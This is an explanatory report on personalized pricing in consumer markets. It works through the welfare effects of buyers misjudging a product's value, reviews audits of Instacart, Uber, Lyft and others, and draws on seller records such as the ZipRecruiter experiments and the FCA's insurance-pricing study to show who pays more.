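Suppose a product costs $20 to supply. Ann and Ben each value it at $60, and Dan values it at $35. Cal believes it is worth $90 to him, but he would value it at $50 if he were informed. A single price of $90 would bring a profit of $70, a price of $60 would bring $120, and a price of $35 would bring $60, so the seller charges $60 if it must set one price. With personal prices, it charges each buyer the most that buyer will pay.

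| | Single price | Gain or loss | Personal price | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $60 | $0 | $60 | $0 |
| Ben | $60 | $0 | $60 | $0 |
| Cal | $60 | −$10 | $90 | −$40 |
| Dan | does not buy | $0 | $35 | $0 |
| Consumer surplus | | −$10 | | −$40 |
| Profit | | $120 | | $165 |
| Total welfare | | $110 | | $125 |

Personal prices raise total welfare by $15, because Dan now gets a product that he values at $15 more than it costs. They raise profit by $45, which consists of that $15 and another $30 from Cal.

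An economist who estimated these results from observed demand would treat the $90 Cal is willing to pay as his benefit. She would record a gain to him of $30 at the single price and $0 at the personal price. By her figures, consumer surplus falls from $30 to $0 and total welfare rises from $150 to $165. She would get the changes right, because Cal buys in both cases and her $40 overestimate of his benefit cancels out. But she would conclude that personal pricing leaves Cal no worse off than if he had bought nothing, when he has lost $40.

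Personal prices can also draw in buyers who overestimate what a product is worth to them. Eve, another potential buyer, believes the product is worth $40 to her, but it is worth only $10. The seller's best single price is still $60, so she doesn't buy. A personal price of $40 earns the seller $20 and leaves her $30 worse off. Society loses $10 because the product cost $20 to supply and gives her only $10 of benefit. Measured by her willingness to pay, the sale would appear to produce a $20 gain. With two buyers like Eve, personal pricing would lower total welfare.

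Cal's error also affects Ann and Ben. If he knew the product was worth $50 to him, the best single price would be $50, and they would each save $10. Personal prices put the cost of a mistake on the person who makes it instead of spreading it across other buyers, as a single price does.

### When personal prices lower total welfare

Bar-Gill works through the general case with a monopolist and straight-line demand. Suppose 100 people have informed values spread evenly from $0 to $100, the product costs $40 to supply, and everyone overestimates its value by the same amount, e. Ideally, the 60 people whose informed values exceed $40 would buy.

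The best single price is (140 + e)/2, so the last person to buy has an informed value of 70 − e/2. For moderate errors this is above $40, and too few people buy. Overestimation then raises total welfare by bringing in some of the people whom the monopoly price would otherwise exclude. With personal prices, everyone who believes the product is worth at least $40 buys it, down to an informed value of 40 − e, so too many people buy. The losses compared with the ideal are

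single price: (30 − e/2)² / 2

personal prices: e² / 2

If e is $10, the single price wastes $312.50 and personal prices waste $50. If e is $30, the single price wastes $112.50 and personal prices waste $450. The two amounts are equal when e is $20, a third of the difference between the highest informed value and the cost. At that point, switching from the single price to personal prices leaves total welfare unchanged but doubles profit from $1,600 to $3,200, while buyers as a group go from breaking even to losing $1,600.

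The result also depends on who makes the largest errors. If errors are proportional to informed value, as when all gym members overestimate their visits by 50 percent, the people who make the largest errors should buy anyway. When production is cheap, little is wasted, but the seller takes more from buyers. Bar-Gill suggests that people with lower informed values can instead make the largest errors if rich buyers pay for expert advice that corrects theirs. When production is cheap, more people with lower informed values then buy things that are worth less to them than the cost of production.

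### Customers who misjudge their own behaviour

When a contract includes later charges, the seller has a reason to find out why a customer is profitable. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, study sellers that use information about whether customers are naive, meaning they don't foresee charges they will end up paying.

Their opening example is a monopoly bank that sets an account fee and a fee a for each unit of overdraft. Its costs are zero. Every customer values a basic account at $3. Light users overdraw 2 − a units and heavy users 4 − a. Suppose a fifth of customers are heavy users. If the bank can't tell who they are, it maximizes average profit per customer,

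5 − a²/2 + 2αa

where α is the share of heavy users. The term a²/2 is the value lost when the fee discourages useful overdrafts, and 2αa is the extra revenue from heavy users. The best fee is a = 2α, or $0.40, with an account fee of $4.28.

These terms are the same whether heavy users value overdrafts highly or overdraw by accident, for example by mistiming bill payments. But once the bank can identify heavy users, why they overdraw matters a great deal.

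| | Heavy users value overdrafts | Heavy users overdraw by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| New offer to heavy users | $11 account fee, free overdrafts | $3 account fee, $2 per unit of overdraft |
| Heavy user's gain, before and after | $5.20, then $0 | −$0.80, then −$4 |
| Average profit, before and after | $5.08, then $6.20 | $5.08, then $5.40 |
| Average total welfare, before and after | $6.12, then $6.20 | $4.92, then $4.60 |

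Customers who want overdrafts will pay $11 for an account that includes them, so the bank doesn't need a fee that discourages overdrafts. Naive customers wouldn't accept that offer, because they don't expect the extra overdrafts. The bank can profit from their mistakes only through the overdraft fee, so it raises that fee as high as it can. In both cases, light users get free overdrafts, pay a $5 account fee, and gain nothing.

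The example suggests two ways to tell the explanations apart. A bank whose heavy users value overdrafts could offer them a lower rate in return for a higher account fee, so a market with heavy users but no such offers points towards naivety. Heidhues and Kőszegi also suggest comparing how customers respond to a fee change announced before they sign and to a surprise change afterwards. The first response shows how much they expect to use the service and the second shows how they actually behave, which helps to identify what they misjudge.

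In the general model, discrimination based on consumers' naivety never makes anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Its effect on total welfare depends on whose purchases the hidden charges distort.

In the bank example, the overdraft fee discourages all customers from making useful overdrafts. The loss grows with the square of the fee, so the harm from a large increase for naive customers exceeds the benefit of lower fees for others. Discrimination can cause a similar loss in credit markets, where lenders offer naive borrowers larger loans than are good for them because those borrowers will pay interest they don't expect. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that discrimination lowers welfare in this market if borrowers are "prudent", meaning that they save more when their future is less certain. Studies find that most people are prudent.

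Sometimes only customers who foresee a charge change their behaviour, such as phone users who give up useful calls to avoid extra fees. A company that could perfectly identify naive customers would charge only them, and the others could call freely. That would maximize total welfare, though naive customers would still pay for their mistakes. Imperfect identification can lower welfare. And if a car dealer sells useless rust-proofing to anyone naive enough to accept it, better information about who is naive doesn't change total welfare, because the dealer would make the same offer anyway. (The main model leaves out mistaken decisions to buy at all, like Eve's.)

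### From misperception to algorithmic harm

Bar-Gill later extended his argument beyond prices. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) define algorithmic harm as exploiting consumers' behavioural biases or lack of information. An algorithm can cause it by setting too high a price for a useful product, or by persuading someone to buy a product of little or no value to them. They warn that the harm can fall disproportionately on women and people of colour. In an interview in Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill says the harm is significantly larger when he pays more "just because I suffered from a greater cognitive bias than you do" than when he pays more because he is richer or likes the product more.

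Bar-Gill and Sunstein's 2025 book *Algorithmic Harm* applies the same distinction to other markets, arguing that algorithms are likely to help well-informed, unbiased consumers and can seriously harm those who are unrealistically optimistic or focused on the short term. CEME's review, *'Algorithmic Harm' by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*, praises the clarity of this division into sophisticated and unsophisticated consumers but raises concerns about what it hides. The criticism seems fair, since someone who reads a mortgage contract expertly may still overestimate how often she will go to the gym. Bar-Gill and Sunstein's 2026 reply to critics, also titled *Algorithmic Harm*, discusses both the drawbacks and the benefits of forbidding personalization.

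### Errors in the other direction

People also undervalue products. Bar-Gill's example is health insurance, which people may undervalue because they underestimate their future medical costs. Personalized pricing does more good in this case, because it brings in people whom a single price would exclude, and buyers keep the difference between what the product is worth to them and the lower value they see in it. Buyers as a group may still be better or worse off than under a single price, because those who would have bought anyway pay more.

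He still expects overestimation to be more common, because sellers profit from encouraging it and from correcting underestimates. He also notes some limits, since praise for one brand may reduce demand for another and people cannot overspend on everything at once.

Even if errors average zero, their effects need not cancel. Suppose two people would each get $50 of benefit from a product, but one overestimates it by $30 and the other underestimates it by $30. If the product costs the seller $15, they face personalized prices of $80 and $20, so the first person loses $30 and the second gains $30. If it costs the seller $25, the seller can no longer profitably serve the second person, who gains nothing, while the first still loses $30.

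### Learning and competition

Cal may not make the same mistake twice. In *The Consumer Protection Paradox*, Hurwitz and Dickinson argue that consumer law wrongly treats people's vulnerabilities as fixed, when experience can make people more sophisticated.

Cal may learn what the product is worth from a disappointing purchase, but learning this costs him $40. For something people buy rarely, like a mortgage, the lesson may come too late to help. Experience doesn't always prevent mistakes either. Research cited by Heidhues and Kőszegi finds that many credit card customers seem to forget or not know about fees, and that many Americans try to avoid overdrafts but often fail. Heidhues and Kőszegi also report from ongoing work that requiring consent before a firm uses personal data doesn't solve the problem, because naive customers don't realize how the firm will use the data and agree too easily.

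Competition is a more serious challenge. CCIA, a technology industry association with an interest in the debate, cites research in which prices fall when rivals use targeted pricing. If a second seller offered Cal the same product and he recognized it as the same, competition could push the price down to $20 and leave him $30 better off despite his error.

How well competition protects a mistaken consumer depends on what he is wrong about. *Consumer Misperception in a Hotelling Model* (Bar-Gill, 2019) distinguishes overestimating the value of both sellers' products from misjudging the value of one relative to the other. Suppose Cal correctly values a rival's product at $50 but believes an identical product under a famous brand is worth $90. If the rival charges $20, the famous brand can charge him $60, which is $10 more than the product is worth to him. Competition limits his loss but doesn't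 eliminate it.

Competition does even less to limit charges that buyers don't foresee. In the bank example, perfect competition leaves the overdraft fee at $0.40, because customers choose a bank by comparing the charges they expect to pay. Banks compete away their profit by paying each customer $0.80 to open an account. If banks then learn which customers are naive, the gain to careful customers falls from $5.08 to $5, because they no longer share in the money made from other people's mistakes. The gain to naive customers falls from $4.28 to $3, and bank profits stay at zero. In some other competitive markets, naive customers can gain from discrimination, because they stop subsidizing careful ones. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that this happens if the hidden charge doesn't rise too much when firms learn who is naive.

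### Who decides what a product is worth

Calling Cal's $90 a mistake may seem paternalistic, since he was willing to pay it. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) describes a continuing disagreement between people who think behavioural research justifies mandates and bans, people who prefer warnings and other nudges that preserve choice, and people who reject paternalism altogether.

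Cal's informed value is what he would pay, given his own tastes, if he had the facts right, so nobody else has to decide what he should like. If he learns the facts and still offers $90, his informed value is $90. Measuring welfare by observed demand isn't neutral either, because it assumes that his beliefs are correct.

The measure is most convincing when there is a fact to check, such as the total fees on a credit card or the number of visits to a gym. It is less convincing for the pleasure of owning a famous brand, since believing in the brand may be part of the pleasure. It is also difficult to apply to self-control problems. In their credit model, Heidhues and Kőszegi judge welfare by what borrowers want when they take out the loan, not by their later preference for putting off repayment. Someone could reasonably give the later preference some weight, but these borrowers still pay interest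 they didn't expect when they signed.

Bar-Gill suggests requiring sellers to tell each customer what the product is worth to that customer, which would let Cal correct his mistake. But Bar-Gill doubts that sellers have this information or could easily get it, since they have little reason to work out how much of a customer's willingness to pay comes from error.

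## How often online prices are personalized

Most evidence about how often sellers personalize prices comes from audits, in which outsiders collect the prices shown to different people and look for the cause of any differences. Auditors have found many differences, but few that clearly depended on shoppers' data. Companies' statements suggest that personalization is more common in discounts than in list prices.

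### How an audit works

An auditor compares visitors who differ in one trait and otherwise look alike to the seller. To test whether a hotel site charges Mac users more, she might set up two identical Mac accounts, one of them as a control, and one PC account. All three request the same rooms at the same moment from the same city. If the Mac and PC prices differ for 12 rooms out of 100, and the two Mac accounts' prices differ for 9, only the extra 3 rooms are possible evidence that the device matters.

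Random price tests are hard to rule out as the cause of a price difference. If a site shows half its visitors a higher price at random, a Mac and a PC will see different prices half the time. Repeating the comparison with the same two accounts may not help, because a site can keep each visitor in the same test group. The auditor needs many new accounts. With four Macs and four PCs, the chance that a random test gives the high price to every Mac and the low price to every PC is 1 in 256.

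Prices can also differ for other reasons. A hotel's last cheap room may sell between two searches. Taxes, rents and delivery costs vary by place. One shopper may have a private coupon or see an app-only offer. Software faults can also cause differences. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Chen, Mislove and Wilson ran 43 copies of the Uber app and found that some briefly received outdated surge prices, so two people standing together could see different fares.

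Auditors can use automated accounts or human volunteers to test for personalized prices. Automated accounts let them control each trait, but a seller that bases prices on years of purchases learns little from an account created last week. Volunteers have real histories, but they differ from one another in many ways. Both methods can miss coupons sent by email and offers that appear only after someone abandons a cart. An audit that finds equal prices is therefore only weak evidence that a seller doesn't personalize prices.

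### Audits from 2012 to 2018

Mikians and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Price and Search Discrimination on the Internet*, checked about 200 online sellers. They varied the browser, operating system, location and browsing history, training one profile to appear "affluent" and another "budget-conscious". Some prices changed with location, and one office-supply site charged less to visitors who arrived from a price-comparison site. The two profiles saw different products in search results, but the researchers found no differences in the prices they were shown for the same product.

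*Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), by Hannak and colleagues, compared the search results that about 300 real users, recruited online, saw on 16 US retail and travel sites with those shown to control accounts running the same searches at the same time. It found personalized prices or rankings on nine sites. Orbitz and CheapTickets gave logged-in members lower prices on some hotels, and Travelocity gave discounts to people on Apple mobile devices. Expedia and Hotels.com randomly placed some visitors in a test group that saw more expensive hotels first, which could have looked like profiling without repeated controls.

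Vissers and colleagues (2014) tracked fares at 25 airlines for three weeks with 66 automated profiles and found no systematic price discrimination, although people particularly suspect airlines of it. Hupperich and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Online Price Differentiation*, built a scanner that imitated many kinds of device and used it to compare prices on hotel and car-rental sites. Location affected some prices, but they found little sign that sites systematically charged more for particular devices or browser settings.

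In the European Commission's 2018 market study, human shoppers searched 160 websites in eight EU countries for televisions, shoes, hotel rooms and flights. About 61 percent of the sites personalized the order of offers. Prices for identical products differed in only about 6 percent of comparisons, and the median difference was below 1.6 percent. The study found no consistent, systematic personalized pricing.

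These audits suggest that steering was more common than personalized list prices. But they are at least eight years old and mostly tested websites, where sellers knew less about visitors than they can learn about someone logged into an app.

### Princeton Review and Tinder

In two well-known cases, the seller did charge groups different prices, and the dispute was about the reason.

The news organization ProPublica found in 2015 that the tutoring company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online test-preparation package, depending on the customer's ZIP code. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to face a higher price. The company said that its prices reflected local costs and competition, and that the effect on Asian customers was incidental. ProPublica's data couldn't show that the company had used ZIP codes as a stand-in for ethnicity or willingness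 to pay.

When the dating app Tinder launched its paid service in the United States in 2015, it charged $9.99 a month to people under 30 and $19.99 to older users. In 2020 the Australian consumer group Choice asked 60 volunteers to look up the price of the same service, and they saw monthly prices from A$6.99 to A$34.37. Prices also varied within age groups, which could mean that Tinder used other personal data, although random price tests could produce the same pattern.

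### Instacart's price tests

The most widely discussed recent audit is *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), an investigation of the grocery delivery app Instacart by the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, working with the nonprofit Consumer Reports and the journalism organization More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in five tests covering two Target and three Safeway stores. In each test, participants filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items from one store at the same time, then sent in screenshots. They chose pick-up or entered the store's own address so that delivery location would not affect prices. Four tests took place over video calls. The fifth took place in person, in a conference room about a mile from the store, and the results looked the same.

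The researchers discarded incomplete and incorrect submissions, which left 193 shoppers. Of the items checked, 74 percent had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C. cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. For items with several prices, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. Basket totals varied by about 7 percent on average. In Seattle, the same groceries cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $123.93.

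Groundwork estimated that such gaps could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7 percent of Instacart's figure for the household's annual grocery spending, $17,424. This looks more like an upper limit than a typical loss. Seven percent is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, so a household would lose $1,200 only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and always got the highest total instead of the lowest. Even the cheapest baskets contained some items at higher prices than other shoppers saw. One shopper with the lowest prices overall saw the highest price for peanut butter and carrots.

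Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It said only 10 retailers took part and most customers saw the standard price. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

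The investigation showed price testing but did not show personalized pricing. Groundwork's researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted what people were charged, and found only small differences that were not statistically meaningful. Shoppers fell into groups that saw identical prices for every item, with seven such groups at one Target store. This pattern would appear whether the groups were random or based on shoppers' profiles. The researchers also had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests, and a sample of 193 could miss a small effect.

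Instacart did have tools for targeting. It told retailers and brands on its website that they could aim offers at new or existing customers, or at people near a competing store. The company also told Groundwork that food brands advertising on its platform might use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Random tests can also supply data for such targeting.

In response, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC within two weeks, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. Instacart ended all item price tests on December 22, 2025. It repeated that the tests had been neither dynamic nor surveillance pricing (Fortune, 2025). It also promised that families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would "see the same prices", in a statement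 quoted in BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*.

That promise still allowed different discounts, as Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and brands could still test promotions on its customers. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for information about its pricing and said its disclosures were hard to find. DoorDash later planned to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, as the FTC was launching a surveillance pricing investigation, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*.

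### Ride fares and promotions

Consumer Reports next tested ride hailing, where fares are hard to compare because they change so quickly. For *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026. They looked up 30 routes remotely, generally within six minutes of one another, and also took test rides in Portland, Oregon. On the typical remote route, the highest group of prices was 42.4 percent above the lowest group.

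Discounts explained much of the spread on two routes that many volunteers checked within the same minute.

| Route | Riders | Fares before discounts | Fares after discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Phoenix area | 18 | About $55 to $60 | $41.21 to $56.96 |
| Lyft, Atlanta | 37 | $12.92 to $14.99 | $2.28 to $14.99 |

Both companies deny that they personalize base fares, and Consumer Reports does not dispute this. They acknowledge using personal data for promotions, such as offers to customers who haven't ridden for a while, but neither gave a full list of that data. Lyft's patents describe a score for a rider's willingness to pay, although a patent doesn't show that a company uses the method.

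The differences in base fares are harder to interpret because Consumer Reports did not control for the number of nearby drivers, pick-up times, traffic or the precise location of each phone. Uber said that imprecise GPS signals can make phones held side by side appear up to 32 feet apart. Lyft said that dozens of people checking the same route could have raised the fare. Christo Wilson, a researcher on the 2015 Uber study, doubted that a few dozen people could have such a large effect in the places tested. CBS News reported similar price differences when eight people in one room requested the same five rides.

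Some of the discounts may not have been real. On one Uber route, a volunteer saw a fare of $65.95 advertised as a discount from $82.08, while 40 others saw almost the same fare. Consumer Reports judged 12.4 percent of the advertised discounts to be fake in this way. Both companies denied offering fake discounts, and Uber argued that its constantly changing prices have no true baseline.

Uber also used the anonymized test data to identify the volunteers in its own records, and found three user errors. Consumer Reports corrected its results, which lowered the median gap from 49.8 to 42.4 percent. Uber could evidently match individual quotes to its records, so it was far better placed than any outsider to explain the differences.

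### What pricing firms' documents show

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight firms that supply pricing tools or advice to hand over information. *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study: Research Summaries* (FTC staff, 2025) presents early findings based on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, Bloomreach, PROS and Revionics.

Together, the six firms had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, travel companies and online casinos. Some of their tools set prices for whole groups of stores. Others built profiles of shoppers, aimed discounts at particular people, or changed the order of search results. The data could include mouse movements, items left in a cart and how much of a video someone had watched. Several firms said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent or margins by 1 to 4 percent.

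The documents show that firms sell tools that can personalize prices, but not how often clients use them that way. The count of 250 clients includes businesses that sell only to other businesses, and some of the firms disputed that their tools set individual prices. The revenue figures are the firms' own claims, and part of the gain could come from better pricing for everyone. To protect confidentiality, the staff described only hypothetical uses. In one, a pharmacy sends a discount to customers who might stop shopping there, but not to regular customers, who would probably buy anyway.

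Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, nevertheless said in the agency's press release that retailers "frequently" used personal information to set targeted prices. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson objected that the staff were releasing early impressions and hypothetical examples instead of "robust factual findings". His criticism was fair with regard to prevalence. Ferguson later replaced Khan and closed the agency's request for public comments less than a week after it had opened, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers' surveillance pricing* (2025). The request had asked shoppers and businesses for their own experiences, which might have helped to show how common the practice was.

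In July 2025, Delta Air Lines' president told investors that the airline was using software from Fetcherr to help set about 3 percent of its domestic fares and aimed to reach 20 percent by the end of the year. He had earlier spoken of eventually offering each customer an individual price. Three senators asked whether Delta planned to charge each passenger the most they would pay. Delta replied that it had never used, tested or planned to use individual prices based on personal data, and that the software worked with aggregated data. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in August 2026, Lindsay Owens, Groundwork's president, quoted Fetcherr describing its "secret sauce" as "all the data we can get our hands on". The quotation suggests what data Fetcherr would like to use, but doesn't show that Delta gave it passengers' personal data.

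Witnesses at that hearing disagreed about how much is known about the prevalence of personalized pricing. *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (2026) called surveillance pricing a "near-ubiquitous feature" of consumer retail, especially online. Hepner, a lawyer at an advocacy group, relied largely on evidence of what the technology can do, but also described two lawsuits. In 2022, California prosecutors accused Target of raising prices in its app when customers entered a store's perimeter, sometimes by $100. An earlier suit accused Farmers Insurance of charging higher premiums to customers who were less likely to leave. Both cases settled before a court ruled on the claims.

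Hedges, the former Visa data chief, told the same hearing that the scale of the practice is hard to assess from outside. He counted 3,143 US patent applications by 23 large companies from 2015 to 2025 for ways to collect consumer data, predict demand, set prices or target discounts. The largest share concerned data collection and related technology, so the total is better evidence of companies' interest in the field than of the prices shoppers pay.

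### Rare, or hidden in discounts?

One view is that personalized pricing remains rare because customers would punish it and because sellers' data are too poor to make it worthwhile. The older audits support this view. So does Instacart's retreat, since public anger ended even tests that apparently used no personal data. Owens cites interviews with 200 US price setters in the 1990s, who said they avoided departing from cost-based prices because customers would think it unfair.

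Customers' dislike doesn't always stop a practice, though. The survey paper *Does everyone have a price?* reports that people also object to some pricing methods that businesses have used for decades. And customers can't punish what they don't notice, so a retailer that fears a backlash has good reason to use private coupons instead of unequal list prices, which shoppers can compare. Fear of a backlash could therefore make personalization harder to see without making it less common.

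Researchers have less direct evidence about the quality of sellers' data. A shop that sees a visitor once may have too little information to earn more from personalized prices than from a well-chosen single price. A ride app or supermarket with years of purchase records is better able to do so. The pricing firms claim gains of a few percent, which would be valuable to a large retailer but perhaps not enough to justify the risk of a scandal.

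The other view is that personalization is common but takes the form of discounts. Uber and Lyft confirm that they personalize their promotions. Consumer Reports cites a University of Nevada, Las Vegas, analysis of about 20 million US rides taken in 2023, with a follow-up for 2025. Between those years, the share of rides with an advertised discount rose from 8.5 to 11.7 percent at Uber and from 1.9 to 21.3 percent at Lyft. The analysis doesn't show how many of the discounts depended on personal data, or whether the companies raised ordinary fares to pay for them.

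The second view fits the evidence better for large companies whose customers log in, while the first still fits better for list prices that any visitor to a website can see. Neither view supports calling personalized pricing "near-ubiquitous". Popular accounts often fail to distinguish unequal prices from personalized ones. Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) says that, increasingly, online shoppers are probably seeing different prices from one another. That may be true, but random tests and changes in demand would also produce different prices, even without personalization.

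None of these sources measures what share of online purchases people make at a personalized price. To do that, an investigator would need a seller's records of the prices and discounts it offered, the data it used, and what each customer would have paid without personalization. Wilson says Uber and Lyft do not allow independent audits. The FTC can demand companies' records, but it sent its 2024 orders to firms that supply pricing tools, and its early findings contained no such figures from the retailers that use those tools.

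## Which buyers pay more

Some researchers and regulators have obtained seller records that outside auditors lack. Their work shows who pays more in several markets, but readers often overinterpret it. A study may find that prices differ between people without finding that vulnerable people pay more, or that vulnerable people pay more on average without showing that their vulnerability is the reason.

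### Price experiments at ZipRecruiter

The most complete study of personalized pricing was done at ZipRecruiter, a job site that charges employers a monthly fee. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), Dubé and Misra report two experiments they ran with the company in 2015. They studied small firms, typically with fewer than 50 employees and one to three jobs to fill. These firms made up nearly half of ZipRecruiter's customers and had been paying $99 a month.

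In the first experiment, 7,867 firms that reached the payment page for the first time saw one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. At $99, 24 percent subscribed, compared with 18 percent at $199 and 11 percent at $399. An extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so nearly all revenue was profit. The company earned about $24 for each firm shown the $99 price and about $44 for each firm shown the $399 price.

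The researchers then fitted a logit model like the one described earlier. Before seeing a price, each firm had answered questions about its location, its type of business and the job it wanted to fill. The researchers turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no variables. The model allowed each variable to affect both how keen a firm was to buy and how sensitive it was to price. With so many variables, an ordinary model would fit chance patterns in the data, so they used LASSO, a method that drops variables that add little. They repeated the estimate 100 times with different random weights on the firms, and chose the prices with the highest expected profit across all 100 versions.

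| Pricing | Price | Revenue per prospective customer | Consumer surplus per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalized, with a $499 cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Personalized prices without a cap raise profit by 19 percent and lower consumer surplus by 25 percent compared with the best single price. Buyers lose about three times as much as the seller gains. With the cap, which ZipRecruiter's managers wanted, profit rises by 8 percent and consumer surplus falls by 2 percent.

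Although buyers lose in total, 63 percent of the firms would face an uncapped personal price below $327. Larger companies that are hiring full-time staff and offer generous job benefits tend to lose, while smaller companies hiring part-time staff are more likely to gain. Dubé and Misra also tried measures of welfare that give extra weight to buyers with little surplus. One rises by 1 percent under personal pricing, and another, which weights such buyers more heavily, rises by 39 percent.

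The 63 percent figure depends on the price used for comparison. Every personal price was above the old price of $99. A firm charged the median personal price of $277 pays $50 less than it would under the best single price of $327, but $178 more than before the study. Dubé and Misra compare with $327 because they expect ZipRecruiter would have learned its demand and raised its price anyway. The company did soon raise its price, to $249 for everyone. Compared with that price, capped personal pricing lowers consumer surplus by 11 percent.

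The second experiment tested the model on new customers in October and November 2015. ZipRecruiter rounded the personal prices down to end in 9 and charged nobody more than $499.

| | $99 | $249 | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective customers | 1,360 | 1,430 | 2,485 |
| Share who subscribed | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Predicted revenue per prospective customer | $25.50 | $38.37 | $41.05 |
| Actual revenue per prospective customer | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |

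The model's predictions were close to the results. Personal prices earned 10 percent more than a price of $249, although the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The test supports the model's estimates of sales and revenue but could not check its estimates of consumer surplus, which nobody can observe directly. The estimated 25 percent loss is especially uncertain because about a quarter of the uncapped prices were above $399, the highest price in the first experiment.

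Dubé and Misra also simulated rules limiting which answers ZipRecruiter could use. They sorted the answers into six groups and tried 62 combinations. Under every combination, buyers as a whole kept at most 87 percent of the surplus they would have had under the best single price. But using less data sometimes hurt them more. Consumer surplus was almost $1 per prospective customer lower when prices depended only on job benefits than when they also depended on company type and the number of openings.

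ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, so the study provides little evidence about vulnerable people. A small firm, like a poor household, may have less to spend, but the experiment did not separate urgent need or error from other reasons for paying more. It also does not follow that poorer households would get lower prices for things they badly need.

### A simulation for Netflix

In *First-Degree Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (2014), Benjamin Shiller used people's web browsing to predict who would subscribe to Netflix, then simulated what would have happened if the company had set personal prices. The results are not evidence of what Netflix charged.

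Shiller (2020) estimates that prices based on browsing histories would raise profit by 12.99 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for prices based only on demographics. An earlier draft, *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016), had slightly higher profit estimates and found that some people would pay nearly double what others would.

The small gain from demographics suggests that traits such as age or income did little to identify who would pay most for Netflix. Comparing average prices between demographic groups could therefore miss large differences between individuals. But Netflix is a poor guide to products that people need urgently, where willingness to pay may depend more on their circumstances.

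### Insurance customers who stay

Better evidence about households comes from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). For *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), the FCA collected insurers' records of home and motor policies and matched some of them to a customer survey.

Insurers estimated the cost of a customer's likely claims, then decided how much margin to add. Most predicted how likely the customer was to renew at different prices. Their models used anywhere from fewer than 50 to more than 400 pieces of information, which could include the customer's browser, where they shopped and the time of day they bought the policy. New customers often paid less than their policy cost the insurer. Most firms then raised the price at successive renewals, a practice known as price walking.

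To compare customers with different risks, the FCA calculated

customer margin = (premium − expected claims) / premium

One analysis found that home insurance customers who had stayed for more than ten years paid a margin about 32 percentage points higher than new customers, after controlling for other observed characteristics. For motor insurance, the difference was about 25 points. If a new home insurance customer has expected claims of £100 and the margin is 20 percent of the premium, the premium is £125. At a margin of 52 percent, it is about £208.

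A comparison of premiums alone can hide this loyalty penalty. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that before the UK banned firms from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones, new motor insurance customers paid £20.76 more on average than existing ones. But existing customers were much less likely to claim, and those who had stayed for years were overpaying for their risk. In home insurance, existing customers paid £95.38 more than new ones before the ban and £49.17 more after it.

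The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, meaning premiums at least 50 percent above the average for their risk. It estimated that they would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average. These figures cover only one year, so they can overstate the lifetime loss of customers who had earlier received a new-customer discount. Frequent switchers kept getting these discounts. Insurers spent much of what some customers overpaid on attracting others, and the FCA found no evidence that insurers' overall profits were excessive.

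Customers who paid high margins tended to know less about the market. The ranges below reflect differences between customers who paid high margins and those who paid very high margins.

| Home insurance customers | Average | Those paying high margins |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly unaware of how their policy compares with others | 55% | Up to 69% |
| Feel they know relatively little about insurance | 21% | Up to 30% |
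| Very comfortable buying insurance online | 66% | As low as 45% |

Some of them may have had good reasons to stay. More than 60 percent of home customers with high margins preferred a brand they trusted over switching regularly for the best deal, compared with 46 percent of all home customers. Others knew they could save money but didn't think switching was worth the trouble.

The evidence that vulnerable consumers pay more is weaker. The FCA defines a vulnerable consumer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. In home insurance, customers on whom insurers earned higher margins more often lived in areas classified as "hard-pressed communities". Some statistical models showed slightly higher margins for vulnerable home insurance customers, but others did not, and the FCA found no evidence that vulnerable motor insurance customers paid more.

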